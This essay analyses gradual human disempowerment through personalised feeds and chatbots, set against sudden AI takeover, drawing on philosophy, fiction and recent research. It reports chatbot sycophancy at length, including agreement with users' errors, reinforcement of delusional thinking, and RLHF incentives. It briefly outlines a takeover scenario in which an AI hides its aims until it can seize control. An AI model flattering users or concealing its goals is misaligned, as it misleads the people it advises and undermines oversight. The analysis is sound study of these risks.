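# Gradual loss of human agency through self-absorption and algorithmic influence, compared with sudden extinction

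## The scenario and the argument for it

The fading scenario is a possible future in which humanity survives, in peace and reasonable comfort, but gradually stops directing its own affairs. People give more and more attention to media feeds and AI systems that reflect their own tastes and opinions, and come to rely on these systems for advice, company and decisions. Over years or generations, they lose the habit of directing their lives and societies, and eventually the ability. Most research on the long-term dangers of AI concerns faster disasters, and whether a slow loss of agency could be as bad remains disputed.

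In the scenario, people lose agency, the ability to form their own beliefs and aims, act on them and affect what happens. A society can also have collective agency, the ability to notice problems, decide on aims and change course. This depends on elections, courts, newspapers, protest and a great deal of ordinary conversation.

### The systems involved

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the posts or videos in a user's feed. When she opens the app, the system uses her past behaviour and that of similar users to estimate how likely she is to watch, like or answer each of many candidate items, and it puts the highest-scoring ones first. It then uses her reactions to make its next estimates. Companies usually set the system to increase something they can measure, such as time spent. Nobody at the company needs to know what she believes or to want her to believe anything in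 particular.

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to continue text by training on an enormous amount of human writing and are then trained further, partly on people's ratings of their answers. People often rate agreeable answers highly, which is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Many chatbots can also book, buy and send things for the user. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant.

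In this scenario, a person is self-absorbed when her attention stays on systems whose output largely follows her own tastes, opinions and moods. This does not imply a character flaw, since a generous and curious person can become self-absorbed in this sense, possibly through her curiosity.

### One day, and the society around it

Some years from now, a payroll clerk might wake to a news summary that her AI assistant has written in the tone she likes, on the subjects she lingered on last week. At work an AI system prepares the payroll and she approves it. She used to check a sample by hand but stopped after two years without finding a mistake. Over lunch she watches short videos. In the afternoon her sister sends an irritable message, and she pastes it into a chatbot. The answer supports her view that her sister is being unfair and includes a draft reply, which she sends. She also asks the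 chatbot which candidate suits her in the coming local election, gets an answer that fits what she has said before, and later votes for that candidate. In the evening she talks for an hour with an AI companion that has a record of everything she has told it and whose replies are always pleasant, and she goes to bed having enjoyed her day.

She chose every step, and most of them saved her trouble, but few, if any, of her beliefs or decisions that day seem to have started with her.

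In this scenario, most people live like this. The trains run and the hospitals are good. Elections take place on schedule, but candidates adopt the positions that software predicts voters will respond to, and voters get their opinions from whatever it predicts they will enjoy reading. Ministers approve software recommendations that they have no time to examine and that are usually better than anything their own staff could have written. Then a slow problem appears that no software measures. For example, fewer people each year might know how to run a town council or settle a quarrel without help. A few citizens notice and write about it, but their articles reach readers who already agree. People are legally free to change course, but they don't, because hardly anyone is still in the habit of starting things.

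The better-known danger from AI is a violent takeover. In the standard account, an AI system grows much more capable than its makers, pursues aims they never intended, hides this until it can win, and then seizes control or kills everyone, perhaps very quickly. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, relayed a warning from people in the AI industry that the technology could exterminate humanity within the decade. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other loss of humanity's long-term potential that is comparably large and permanent, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. A takeover has an attacker that people would resist if they could, whereas the fading scenario needs no attacker or malfunction, since every system in it may be doing what its user asked. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls sudden existential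 risks decisive and gradual ones accumulative.

### Six premises

Anyone who wants to rank the fading scenario with extinction has to defend six premises.

1. People give growing attention to systems that reflect them. The claim covers trust as well as hours: people bring to these systems questions that they once took to a friend, a book or a doctor.
2. These systems change what people believe and want. A change in wants that comes from the very system serving those wants is a preference shift. If no such shifts occur, a feed merely supplies a demand that existed anyway.
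3. The changes reduce agency. Influence alone would not show this, because teachers and friends also change what people believe and want, and often leave them better able to run their lives.
4. Individual losses add up to a loss of collective agency. Societies have always coped with a good deal of passivity, and most citizens have never attended a council meeting. The premise therefore needs some way for the losses to compound, or to reach the minority who do the steering.
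5. People and institutions do not correct this in time. "In time" means before a point of no return, the moment after which recovery is no longer realistically possible, whether or not anyone notices it.
6. The result is permanent and bad enough to rank with extinction. Permanence and badness need separate arguments. A society could lose its agency for three centuries and then recover it, or lose it for good and, on some views of what makes life go well, be none the worse.

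The argument needs all six premises to hold, so it can be improbable even if each premise is likely. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 26% (0.8⁶). At 90% each the figure is 53%, and at 50% it is under 2%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the figures only illustrate how much the conclusion depends on the later premises, where evidence is scarcest. Researchers can test premises 1 to 3 on living people with surveys and experiments. Premises 4 and 5 concern whole societies, for which history is a rough guide, and premise 6 combines a forecast with a value judgement.

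Even if a later premise fails, the earlier ones still describe harm. If the first three hold and the fourth fails, very large numbers of people live diminished lives in a society that can still act, including on their behalf. If only the fifth fails, the world goes through some bad decades and then repairs the damage. A society could also lose the ability to direct its future in another way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, whatever happens to their attention.

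### Where the premises come from

Most of the argument is older than AI. Premises 3 and 4 appear in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), where the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville asked what kind of despotism democratic nations had to fear. He answered that it would be mild, and so unlike anything before it that the words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit. He pictured a crowd of equal people living apart, each busy with small pleasures and a stranger to the fate of the rest, under a power that supplies their needs, manages their concerns and keeps them in "perpetual childhood".

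Tocqueville argued that people lose agency through disuse. As the power takes over one concern after another, they have less occasion to exercise it and less to gain from doing so. He thought losing freedom was most dangerous in the minor details of life, because interference there comes every day and wears down the will without provoking a revolt. He concluded that collective agency suffers too, since people who have given up the habit of governing themselves will choose their governors badly, so elections can continue after they no longer serve their purpose.

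Tocqueville gives little support to premises 5 and 6, though. He called a constitution with free elections at the top and state guardianship everywhere below a "short-lived monster". He thought the nation would tire of it and either create freer institutions or submit to a single master. He also listed counterweights that a democracy could deliberately build, including local elected bodies, private associations, independent courts and, above all, a free press, which he thought was enough to keep servitude from ever being complete. The guardian he described was also a central government. Companies that compete for attention have no common plan for their users, and users can leave one for another, although each company has its own reasons to hold them.

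The picture behind premise 1 comes from E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909). Vashti lives alone in a small underground room with buttons for food, music, clothing, literature and friends. She knows several thousand people but can spare her son only five minutes. When he asks her to visit him in person, she objects that she can see him already. The apparatus doesn't transmit the nuances of his expression, but she considers the image good enough. She feels lonely for a moment when the call ends, but seeing the buttons revives her. Forster also suggested why such absorption would deepen. The less Vashti deals with the world directly, the more it frightens her. She retreats from the tunnel outside her door, and when she flies over the Himalayas she has the window covered because mountains give her no ideas.

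At the end of the story, the Machine breaks down after its users have lost the knowledge to repair it, and those who depend on it die. Some present-day writers expect something similar. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long. If he is right, fading and extinction differ partly in timing, and premise 6 becomes easier to defend, but the scenario is no longer the comfortable one.

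In the American media critic Neil Postman's reading, Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* illustrates premise 2, that the system alters the wants it serves. Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) contrasts Huxley with George Orwell. Orwell warned of oppression from outside, while in Huxley's vision, Postman wrote, "no Big Brother is required", and people come to love what weakens them, including the technologies that undo their ability to think. In Postman's summary, Orwell's state controls people by inflicting pain and Huxley's by inflicting pleasure. This is a contrast between two novels, and Postman presented it as a possibility. He was also writing about television, which sent the same programme to everyone. Forster's Machine was just as uniform. Vashti finds her bed too large but cannot complain, because beds are the same size all over the world. A feed that adapts to each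 user is newer, and premise 2 is more plausible for it than for television or the Machine.

The main predecessor of premise 5 is *What failure looks like*, a March 2019 post on the forum LessWrong by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Christiano (2019) set aside the image of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise and began with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob find out whether he should vote for her has no comparable measure of success. Machine learning works by trial and error on a vast scale, so it makes persuading Bob much easier and does far less to help him think. Similarly, raising people's reported satisfaction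 is easier to measure than helping them live well, and reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. Time spent on an app is also easy to measure, which connects the post to premise 2.

Christiano then supported premise 4 by following the gap through institutions. Companies seek profit in ways that increasingly amount to manipulating customers. Legislators pass laws that seem to address problems, and eventually that appearance depends on weakening the public's ability to perceive the problems. For a while people notice such failures, choose better measures and forbid the worst abuses. As the system grows more complex, making these corrections becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand the work to automated methods, which again optimize for something measurable.

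Christiano expected people to resist but fail. Popular reform movements would sense that something was wrong without knowing what to change. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would sincerely disagree, because people really would be getting richer for a time and the damage would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He compared it with "going out with a bang", in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis and automated institutions fail one after another. He thought the slow failure could turn into the fast one.

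The post is a forecast from general principles and contains no data. Its weakest point is the order of events. Repair has to become too hard for human reasoning before people have repaired enough, and Christiano gives reasons to fear that order but doesn't show that it is the likely one. Absorbed users play little part in his story, where the pressure comes from measurable targets in business and government. The fading scenario adds a population that is less and less inclined to object.

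For years, mainly specialists discussed these ideas. In October 2026, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, a CBS News report by Shaun Raviv, introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience. Its headline described this as perhaps the hardest AI doom scenario to stop. Its summary line cited researchers who want preparations to begin now, including one who called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

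## What human agency is and how it can be lost without force

A loss of agency is easy to recognise when someone uses force. In the fading scenario nobody uses force and people still make choices all day, so whether they have lost any agency depends on what agency consists of. It has at least four components: the ability to reason, plan and carry out a plan; a range of options worth choosing between; independence of judgment, meaning that a person's beliefs and aims are her own; and influence, meaning that her actions affect what happens.

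These usually go together, but any of them can be missing. A retired judge in a nursing home may think as clearly and independently as ever but have few decisions left to make. A six-year-old king has influence, because ministers act on his word, but hardly any ability. A voter may study the candidates for weeks but have almost no influence on the result, because one party always wins the district by forty points. In the fading scenario, people would probably lose independence of judgment first and then ability, through disuse, while still having plenty of options.

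According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, freedom concerns the ability to act without constraint and, on some views, the resources and power to get what one wants. Autonomy concerns whether those wants are independent and authentic. A person in the gradual scenario could be very free and still lack autonomy.

### Two accounts of autonomy

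The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave one of the best-known accounts in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). As Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains, Raz thought of an autonomous person as part author of her own life, and he set three conditions for becoming one:

- suitable mental abilities, including rational competence, the ability to plan and some self-awareness
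- an adequate range of options
- independence from coercion and manipulation

Raz illustrated the condition about options with two invented people. A man trapped in a pit can choose only between trivial things. A hounded woman can think of nothing except how to stay alive. Neither is autonomous, although both make decisions constantly. The man in the pit would be no more autonomous with ten thousand trivial choices, so the number of videos in a feed is little evidence of its users' autonomy, although they, unlike him, can leave.

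Raz also distinguished the capacity for autonomy from actually living autonomously. He thought the capacity was valuable only because using it is valuable. On this view, people who could direct their lives but never do are missing what matters, even if their faculties are intact.

One objection is that Raz never made clear what counts as an adequate range of options. His test was whether a person's options let her exercise, over her life, all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining, feeling affection and occupying the mind. Wall replies in *Autonomy and Options* that the Old Order Amish, a strict religious farming community, offer their members all of this but plainly do not offer an autonomous life. He concedes that a longer list of capacities might repair the test. Without one, the comfortable citizens of the fading scenario would also pass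 it.

The independence condition is also awkward to apply to software. For Raz, coercion and manipulation are wrong because they subject one person's will to another's, and the chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* accordingly describes his account as deeply relational. Natural obstacles need not invade autonomy in the same way. A recommender system falls between manipulation and a natural obstacle, because the company means to hold the user's attention but perhaps nobody means her to end up with the opinions she gets.

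In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. Someone scrolling through videos at midnight may want to watch another one and also want not to want it. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for a wish that a particular desire be the one that moves us to act. A person's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. An addict who hates his craving lacks this freedom. So does a "wanton", Frankfurt's term for someone who has desires but doesn't care which of them wins.

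This account describes a common complaint about feeds well, but it has trouble with deeper influence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains, somebody could brainwash a person into endorsing her own motives. Her desires would then fully agree, and on the strictest versions of such accounts she would count as governing herself. If a feed changed both what its user wanted and how she felt about wanting it, she would pass Frankfurt's test, and a more thorough change would make her pass more easily. A similar problem arises with adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have adjusted to what they can get.

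Some philosophers respond by adding conditions on how the endorsement came about. They then have to distinguish histories that leave a person self-governing from those that don't, which is hard to do without assuming the idea of self-government they set out to explain.

### Situational disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, needed a definition they could apply to transcripts of people talking to a chatbot, where a person's whole life is out of view. They therefore asked what it means to be empowered within a given situation, whatever its limits. A prisoner and a millionaire have very different amounts of power, but either can understand his circumstances or be wrong about them. The opposite, situational disempowerment, comes in degrees and can take three forms:

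1. the person has a false picture of the facts
2. she makes value judgments that are untrue to her own values, which they call inauthentic
3. what she does, or what is done for her, does not fit her values

By values they mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might give her a false belief, such as that the site is degraded scrubland when it is really a forest with endangered species. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but be pressured during the conversation, without noticing, into accepting that economic needs should come first. Her value judgment would then not be her own. Or she might have the facts right and her values intact, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write her public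 comment. If the comment doesn't express her position, the error is in her action rather than in her beliefs or values. The first two errors could equally lead her to protect land she would have been happy to build on.

Sharma and colleagues deny that deference, behaviour change or lost skills are disempowering by themselves. Children rightly defer to their parents, and some adults willingly enter relationships in which another person has authority. Nearly all technology changes behaviour, usually by design. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but has not lost power in their sense. In each case they ask what happens to the person's beliefs, value judgments and actions, so losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her or to act on it.

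These exclusions are sensible, since without them most teachers and tools would count as disempowering. But the definition covers outcomes and ignores capacities, so a person whose judgment was slowly weakening would not count as disempowered as long as her assistant kept getting things right. That period could be the most important one in the fading scenario. The definition also doesn't separate AI's effects from ordinary human error, because everyone has some false beliefs. An analyst can, however, look for whether a conversation moves someone further from the truth or from her own values.

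### Delegating without losing control

Some definitions are broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used a description of "loss of human agency and autonomy" that begins with people delegating key decisions to AI systems. Taken literally, this would include an investor who compares three pension funds and then lets software manage the one she picked. That seems too broad, because she set the aim and can change her mind.

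The ordinary users who took part in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much of the work an AI agent should do, how closely people should stay involved, how far the agent should lead, and who should have authority over important decisions. Their answers also depended on whether they valued taking part in the activity itself. For example, someone can gladly let software do her tax return and still want to plan her own holiday, even if software would plan a better one.

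A reasonable test of whether someone has delegated a task or lost control of it is whether she can still judge how it is going and take it back. The payroll clerk in the imagined day passed this test while she checked a sample by hand. After years without checking, she might be unable to spot an error or do the payroll herself, even though the company still needs her approval and she never decided to give anything up. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of this result, in which a person keeps nominal authority but has no moral connection to what happens. More approval requests may not help, since people who receive too many start approving them out of habit and can end up in the chain of decisions mainly to take the blame.

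Wall argues that a person who freely chooses to hand over all her decisions does not remain autonomous. An autonomous life might require only that she chose it autonomously, or it might require that she keep making her own decisions as she lives it. Wall adopts the second view because someone who freely gives up her freedom still loses her later autonomy. He adds that this view must leave room for binding commitments such as marriage, so it cannot require people to keep every option open.

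### Four hard cases

Sharma and colleagues themselves discussed navigation and deference. The other verdicts in this table come from applying each account to a case its author did not consider.

| Case | Raz | Frankfurt | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | No loss | No loss if the driver is content to rely on it | No loss |
| A trusted doctor | No loss unless the doctor manipulates | No loss while the patient endorses her own trust | No loss unless she is misled or acts against her values |
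| A chatbot's message, sent unread | Capacity intact, but less authorship | No loss if the sender is content with his motive | Loss if the message misstates what he thinks or values |
| The whispering earring | Loss | Loss once the wearer has no wishes about her wants | Probably a loss, because she no longer judges what matters |

Drivers who rely on satellite navigation lose a skill but can reach more places, and they still pick the destination, so the trade doesn't seem to reduce their agency overall. It could for a sailor who has built her life around steering by the stars, because she values the skill itself. It would also reduce agency if the device began choosing destinations, which is closer to what an algorithmic feed does.

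The doctor is a harder case because the patient may understand very little of the advice she follows. Enoch's *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* distinguishes non-alienation, which means that a life fits the person's deep commitments, from sovereignty, which means that she has the final say. If a man on a diet is about to give in to a dessert and his son takes it away, the son brings the man's life closer to his commitments but overrides his father's decision. A good doctor respects both values because she advises and the patient can refuse or ask someone else. But a doctor could also convince a patient, over many years, that she is unfit to judge anything about her own body. The patient might fully endorse her obedience, so nothing is wrong on Frankfurt's account, but she has lost autonomy on accounts that make self-trust a condition of it.

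Suppose a man asks a chatbot to answer his partner's hurt message and sends the reply without reading it. He chose to send it, and he could have written his own. Yet *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice to use an AI-written text does not by itself establish control over the act the text performs. If the reply happens to say what he would have said, his action is not misaligned under Sharma and colleagues' definition, so whether it counts as misaligned depends on luck. Their own material suggests that people can mind for another reason, since some users who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot later regretted them and said "it wasn't me". If the man values answering his partner himself, sending the chatbot's reply conflicts with that value whatever the reply says.

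The last case is fictional and comes from Scott Alexander's (2012) *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, a story now known as "The Whispering Earring". The earring first tells a new wearer, "Better for you if you take me off." If she ignores this, it never repeats the warning and starts advising her on her decisions. Its advice is always better than anything she would have thought of, and it serves her own happiness. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted obeying it. The earring advises her first on major decisions, then on breakfast, and finally on individual muscle movements, giving instructions that she comes to follow by reflex. She usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large, happy family. When priests prepare the wearers' bodies for burial, they find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, has wasted away.

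The wearer has plenty of options and nobody coerces her, so on Raz's account the loss is in her mental abilities and her authorship of her life. On Frankfurt's account, she seems free as long as she is glad to obey, then becomes a wanton at some point that nobody would notice. The result is mixed under Sharma and colleagues' definition, because her actions suit her but she has lost the ability to sense what matters to her, which is a kind of lost skill they do count. They also warn that an AI risks disempowering a person when it substitutes its own value judgments for hers, however good its intentions.

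Not everyone agrees that the earring's wearer has lost anything. The LessWrong essay *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* treats the earring as a prosthesis. The writer takes stimulants for ADHD, which he says help him do what he already wanted to do, and he sees the earring as a stronger aid of the same kind. He asks why it should matter that brain tissue no longer does the work if the earring preserves the wearer's goals, memories and relationships. A commenter answered that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would win more games by copying a computer's moves but would play less chess. That reply works for activities that people value doing, but the main disagreement is over whether it extends to a whole life. When a reader said she wouldn't care, Alexander asked whether she would swallow a worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and lived a better version of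 her life.

Another early reader complained that the wasted brain made the danger too obvious, and proposed a pair of glasses that make swindlers look dishonest and salad taste wonderful. The wearer sets their strength with a knob and makes every decision herself. The glasses are closer to a recommender system, which also arranges what people see and leaves the choice to them, although nobody has tuned it for their benefit. Enoch's analysis of nudges, which steer people by arranging their choices, fits the glasses better than the three accounts in the table do. A worker whose employer makes a good pension plan the default can opt out, and she ends up with a plan that suits her because of how someone else arranged the form. The fit between her life and her commitments therefore no longer comes from her own choice.

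### Individual and collective agency

All these accounts concern individuals, but collective agency needs more than capable individuals. A commuter can choose between cars but can't single-handedly choose to have a railway. The city has to decide that through its council, budget and elections. If those stop working, the city can't decide, however independent its residents are.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human agency as the practical ability of humanity as a whole, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People need not supervise every action or understand every machine. The paper separates how much influence humans have at a given time from the probability that they lose it for good, and it does not count dependence or temporary delegation as permanent loss. For example, a society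 that let software run its ports for ten years would still have its agency if it could take them back.

People can therefore be empowered as individuals while being collectively helpless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who values deep friendships, understands the people around her and invests in them faithfully, but lives where distance or other people's priorities keep such friendships from lasting. By their definition, she is fully empowered. The same would be true of a citizen who correctly sees that her government no longer responds to anyone and who acts on her values by writing to it every week.

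For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in spring 2025, using diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Participants most often said that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives, but they seldom felt more able to shape institutions or society. A German actor and writer, asked about AI's effects on society, said, "I can't stop it." The sample is small and includes only heavy users, and people can feel capable without being capable. Still, the results suggest that asking people whether they feel in control of their own lives would be a poor way to find out whether their society can change course.

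The separation may not last. Raz pointed out that some personal options exist only because a society maintains them. Anyone can design buildings, but being an architect requires a recognised profession, and being married requires an institution of marriage. If a society could no longer maintain or reform such institutions, its members would eventually have fewer options, even if they had kept their own judgment.

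## How people become absorbed in their own reflection

The argument's first premise is that people give growing attention to systems that reflect them. Writers who worry about this often turn to the myth of Narcissus. In the Roman poet Ovid's version, which Baylor University's *Tiresias and Narcissus in Ovid* reproduces in English, Narcissus doesn't at first know he is in love with himself, though people tend to remember him as a vain boy who does. He bends over a pool to drink, sees a beautiful boy and takes him for somebody else. The mistake is understandable, because the boy smiles when he smiles, cries when he cries, and moves his lips as if answering. Narcissus eventually realizes the boy is his reflection and says "I am he", but he still can't leave. He wastes away beside the pool, and even in the underworld he goes on gazing into the water.

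### McLuhan and Vallor on Narcissus

In *The Gadget Lover*, a chapter of *Understanding Media* (1964), the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan based his reading of the myth on Narcissus mistaking his reflection for another person. He derived the name Narcissus from the Greek word *narcosis*, or numbness, and argued that the boy was numb rather than vain. For McLuhan, every technology extends some part of the body, as the wheel extends the foot. The extension relieves a strain, but the nervous system can bear its intensity only by dulling perception, so people fail to recognise the extension as their own. Fascinated, they adapt to it until they form a "closed system" with it. McLuhan thought Narcissus would have felt very differently if he had known the reflection was his own. Ovid's ending counts against this, because Narcissus does recognise himself and the knowledge doesn't help him.

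McLuhan took his physiology from medical theories of disease and conceded that their originators had not meant them to explain technology. He also applied the idea to canoes, clocks and radio, so it doesn't explain why a feed that adapts to its user should absorb her more than a radio does. But people can also fail to recognize their own reflection in a feed. Someone who lingers on two videos about burglary might see twenty more that week and conclude that burglary is rising, when only her own viewing has changed.

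The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the same myth in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), but the reflection she describes is of humanity as a whole. In an interview with New Humanist (2024), she compared a language model's algorithm to the surface of a mirror and its training data to the light that falls on it. The model returns patterns from existing human writing, and people mistake the reflection for a mind. Her main fear is that dependence on these mirrors could leave people "captive like Narcissus" and unwilling to move on from what they see (*The AI Mirror*, Stanford Social Innovation Review). Lee (2025) considers her most original point to be that people treat systems that extrapolate from old data as guides to what is possible (*Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*).

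Vallor's further claim that an AI mirror can reflect only the past doesn't follow from its having only past data. A system trained on old proofs can combine their steps into one that nobody has written before, as mathematicians do. Her worry about values holds up better, since a society could still take its moral ideas from systems trained on old ones. Whether there is a mind behind the reflection remains in dispute. Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror* (2024) contrasts her view with that of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks language models understand language in much the same way as people do. This dispute matters less for self-absorption, because even a system with a mind could repeat people's own opinions back to them, as flattering courtiers do to a king.

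A more basic problem with the mirror comparison is that a mirror adds nothing, while a feed consists largely of other people's posts and a chatbot can bring up a study its user has never heard of. Even the "you" in a personalised feed comes partly from other people. The New Atlantis' *AI Is a Hall of Mirrors* argues that such systems get their power from modelling everyone who is not you, and gives the example of a music service that keeps suggesting lullabies because one put a listener's child to sleep for a couple of weeks. Vallor herself accepts, in a passage that appears in Raicu's *Beyond the Reflective Surface*, that AI systems show people a partial and often distorted view of themselves. A feed may also change what its user wants, and so help to make the person it reflects. Unlike Narcissus's pool, a feed can also earn money for its owner from the time people spend looking at it.

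Echo, a nymph in Ovid's story of Narcissus, is a better comparison for chatbots than the pool. She can only repeat the ends of other people's sentences. When Narcissus meets her, before he finds the pool, he shouts that he would rather die than let what is his be hers, and she answers, "What's mine is yours!" She repeats his words but changes their meaning. A chatbot can similarly return a user's idea with arguments, examples and a confident tone that the user never supplied.

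### What counts as self-absorption

Since these systems always add something, self-absorption is a matter of degree. One way to judge it is to ask how much of what a user sees would have changed if she had held the opposite opinions or liked different things. A printed newspaper would have been the same. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) gives an example in which the answer changes almost completely. Two people ask a chatbot about intermittent fasting, one hopefully and the other doubtfully. It tells the first that the evidence is encouraging and the second that the case looks weak, and it assures both that they are right. A person is self-absorbed when most of her attention goes to material that would change with her opinions or tastes.

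This self-absorption differs from narcissism as a personality trait, which involves a lasting sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration. A shy man who worries about his heart might spend his evenings watching videos about heart disease and asking a chatbot about his pulse. Nearly everything he sees follows from his own fear, even though he doesn't admire himself.

Loneliness, the distress of having less company than one wants, can lead to self-absorption but isn't the same thing. In a book excerpt in The Wire, Saikat Majumdar describes a talking doll popular among elderly people in South Korea, many of whom are lonely. He also describes people who prefer chatbots to human partners because a chatbot responds exactly as they would like. One woman, who may not be lonely, said of her chatbot boyfriend, "I'm in control".

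Escapism is a wish to get away from one's own life. A long novel satisfies that wish well, partly because its author knew nothing about the reader. Someone who spends the evening going over a family quarrel with a chatbot doesn't get this escape, because they are still thinking about their own life.

This kind of absorption most resembles the filter bubble, an information diet from which software has removed most of what the user would dispute. But a feed can absorb someone without hiding the other side. If she always stops to read her opponents' most infuriating posts, the feed will show her more of them, and her moods will still determine what she sees. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that search engines select from existing material, while language models generate new material on demand. A chatbot user can therefore get support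 for an idea that nobody else has ever defended. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) also describes a feed's relationship with its user as largely one-way, while a chatbot and its user shape each other's messages turn by turn.

### How training on approval produces agreement

Companies train chatbots on human approval in two stages. First, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers they choose. The company then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

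*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training on human feedback affects a chatbot's tendency to agree with users. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief and the chatbot would have agreed 30% of the time before training. If agreeing answers all score one point higher than corrections, training raises that figure to about 54% with β = 1 and 76% with β = 2. If corrections score higher, the same training makes agreement rarer.

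To test whether agreeing with users' errors earns higher scores, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or an unfounded challenge to the chatbot's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they then had a chatbot produce several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with errors increased on those prompts and fell on the rest. Training on approval can therefore encourage flattery on a large minority of questions. It has little effect where the chatbot already gives the right answer almost every time, because there are few agreeing answers to promote.

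Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the problem should be worst when users rate the answers to their own questions. The thumbs-up button in a chatbot app collects ratings of this kind. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update and, as Cheng and Reshidi note, attributed its sycophancy partly to giving such ratings too much weight.

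Seeking the user's approval can't be the whole cause, however, because language models are also swayed by claims that don't come from the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift their answers toward a claim in their input even when nobody presents it as the user's belief. When a seemingly reliable source in the same prompt contradicted the user, the models followed the source more often than the user.

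Cheng and Reshidi show that a company could also benefit from a chatbot that flatters users even if nobody rewarded agreement. In their mathematical model, a user doesn't know how reliable a chatbot is in her field, and the company wants it to look as reliable as advertised. A very well-informed source can give answers far from what the user expects, so a company whose chatbot is less reliable than advertised gains by exaggerating, which pushes answers away from the user's opinion. This holds if users check every answer equally often. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does better to keep some answers close to what users already think, because errors there are less likely to be noticed. The model describes an incentive and isn't evidence that any company reasons this way, but it suggests that users contribute to the problem by rarely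 looking up things they already believed. Checking everything equally often wouldn't fully solve the problem, since users would then get exaggeration instead of flattery.

### How agreement raises confidence

Suppose a user gives a false idea a 10% chance of being true, and a chatbot agrees with it. How much this should raise her confidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the chatbot would agree if the idea were true divided by the probability that it would agree if the idea were false. If she thinks it endorses 80% of true ideas and 40% of false ones, the ratio is 2. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, she should multiply her odds by 2 each time the chatbot agrees. Her odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 32 to 9 after five agreements, a probability of about 78%.

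A user who knows that the chatbot agrees with everything should stay at 10%, because agreement is equally likely whether the idea is true or false and the ratio is 1. If another user knows that half of its replies are automatic agreement and the other half are as informative as the first user believed, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.29.

| Agreements so far | User who trusts the chatbot | User who knows half its replies are automatic | User who knows it always agrees |
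|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 13% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 47% | 19% | 10% |
| 4 | 64% | 23% | 10% |
| 5 | 78% | 28% | 10% |

The arithmetic counts each agreement as separate evidence. This overstates the weight of even an honest adviser's repeated agreement, because asking one doctor the same question five times does not produce five independent opinions.

As the trusting user grows surer of the idea, she is likely to state it more firmly, leave out her doubts and ask questions that assume it is true. The chatbot then bases its next reply on these messages and on its own earlier agreement. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined chat logs from 19 people who had shown delusional thinking and found that a two-way loop of this kind fitted the messages better than influence from the user alone.

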